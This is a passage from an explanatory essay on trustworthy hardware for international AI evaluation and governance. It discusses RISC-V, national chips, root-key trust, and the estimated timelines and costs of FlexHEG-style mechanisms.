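RISC-V is open in a more limited sense. It is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands, and anyone may use it without paying for a licence. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. A state can therefore build RISC-V processors without permission from Intel or Arm, but a company can also build a closed RISC-V chip with its own root key and secret firmware. NVIDIA's accelerators are no easier for outsiders to check even though each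 reportedly contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, some of which are used in a management processor with access to everything in the chip.

RISC-V makes it easier to build an open processor. Researchers have used it for Keystone, an open-source framework for enclaves. Bellemare notes that Keystone still needs hardware with a secure root key, so someone has to make that hardware and vouch for it.

### National processors

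A country can also try to make its own processors. The French company SiPearl designed the Rhea1 server processor as part of a European programme. It uses cores from Arm in Britain, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. If SiPearl held the root key, the US government could not get a false certificate from an American vendor, but the French government might get one from SiPearl. A test of a large model would also need an accelerator, probably still from NVIDIA.

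China has gone further. Besides Hygon and Huawei, it has domestic factories and Loongson, which designs processors with its own instruction set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key manufacturing technology and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. Chinese users have less to fear from the US government as China designs and makes more of its own chips.

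A national chip thus protects its own country's users but makes everyone else depend on that country. The Singaporean institute might prefer a French chip if it worried more about American spying than French spying, but the American developer might then refuse to upload its weights. A neutral country's chip could be acceptable to both, but Crypto AG's customers also chose a supplier partly because it was Swiss. A national chip with an open design that foreign inspectors could check would be safer, but it would need most of the oversight that FlexHEG requires.

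### Time, cost and factories

Published estimates of when such hardware could be ready vary with how deeply it has to be built into the chip:

| Source | What would be ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | One version of FlexHEG, designed and tested, for adding to existing chips | Less than 2 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG added to existing chips or installed through firmware, if this proves straightforward | 2 to 4 years |
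| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new accelerators that have replaced older ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing earlier work | Controls built into leading companies' chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread widely |

These periods run from the start of a serious effort. In April 2026, 17 months after Scher and Thiergart's survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still put FlexHEG in its "requires R&D" category, which covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype, but it only measures power use. The same 2026 taxonomy classes a requirement for several parties' signatures before a training run as "speculative".

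Petrie and Aarne think an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in FlexHEG grants in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general. Fitting every accelerator would cost far more. Petrie and Aarne guess roughly that data centres would normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the overhead might rise from 5% to 10% if two blocs each supplied their own parts.

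A further objection is that few companies can make the chips. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors, so even a jointly designed accelerator would probably come from Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts this as an advantage because inspectors have few factories to watch, but warns that the advantage will shrink as other countries catch up. It also ranks a backdoor that a state adds during design or manufacture as a more serious threat than state attacks on individual chips, because the backdoor would affect an entire production run.

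The guarantee processor is easier to make than the accelerator, but still complex. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, though they say less could work. The same fraction of the older H100's transistors would be about 400 million, roughly 100,000 times as many as the 6502 has.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware does not have to be impossible to break if breaking it leaves evidence, because a state that wanted to cheat would have to attack thousands of chips. This is a good answer to doubts about tamper-proofing when the goal is to enforce a treaty, but it is less reassuring to an evaluator or developer, who can lose a secret through one device.

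Cost and speed are smaller obstacles for an evaluator than for a treaty body, though, because an evaluator needs only a few trustworthy machines rather than millions. Petrie and colleagues expect that even a few prototypes could make internationally verifiable tests of AI models possible. Allied institutes could share the cost of such machines, inspect them more thoroughly than ordinary servers and accept slower performance.
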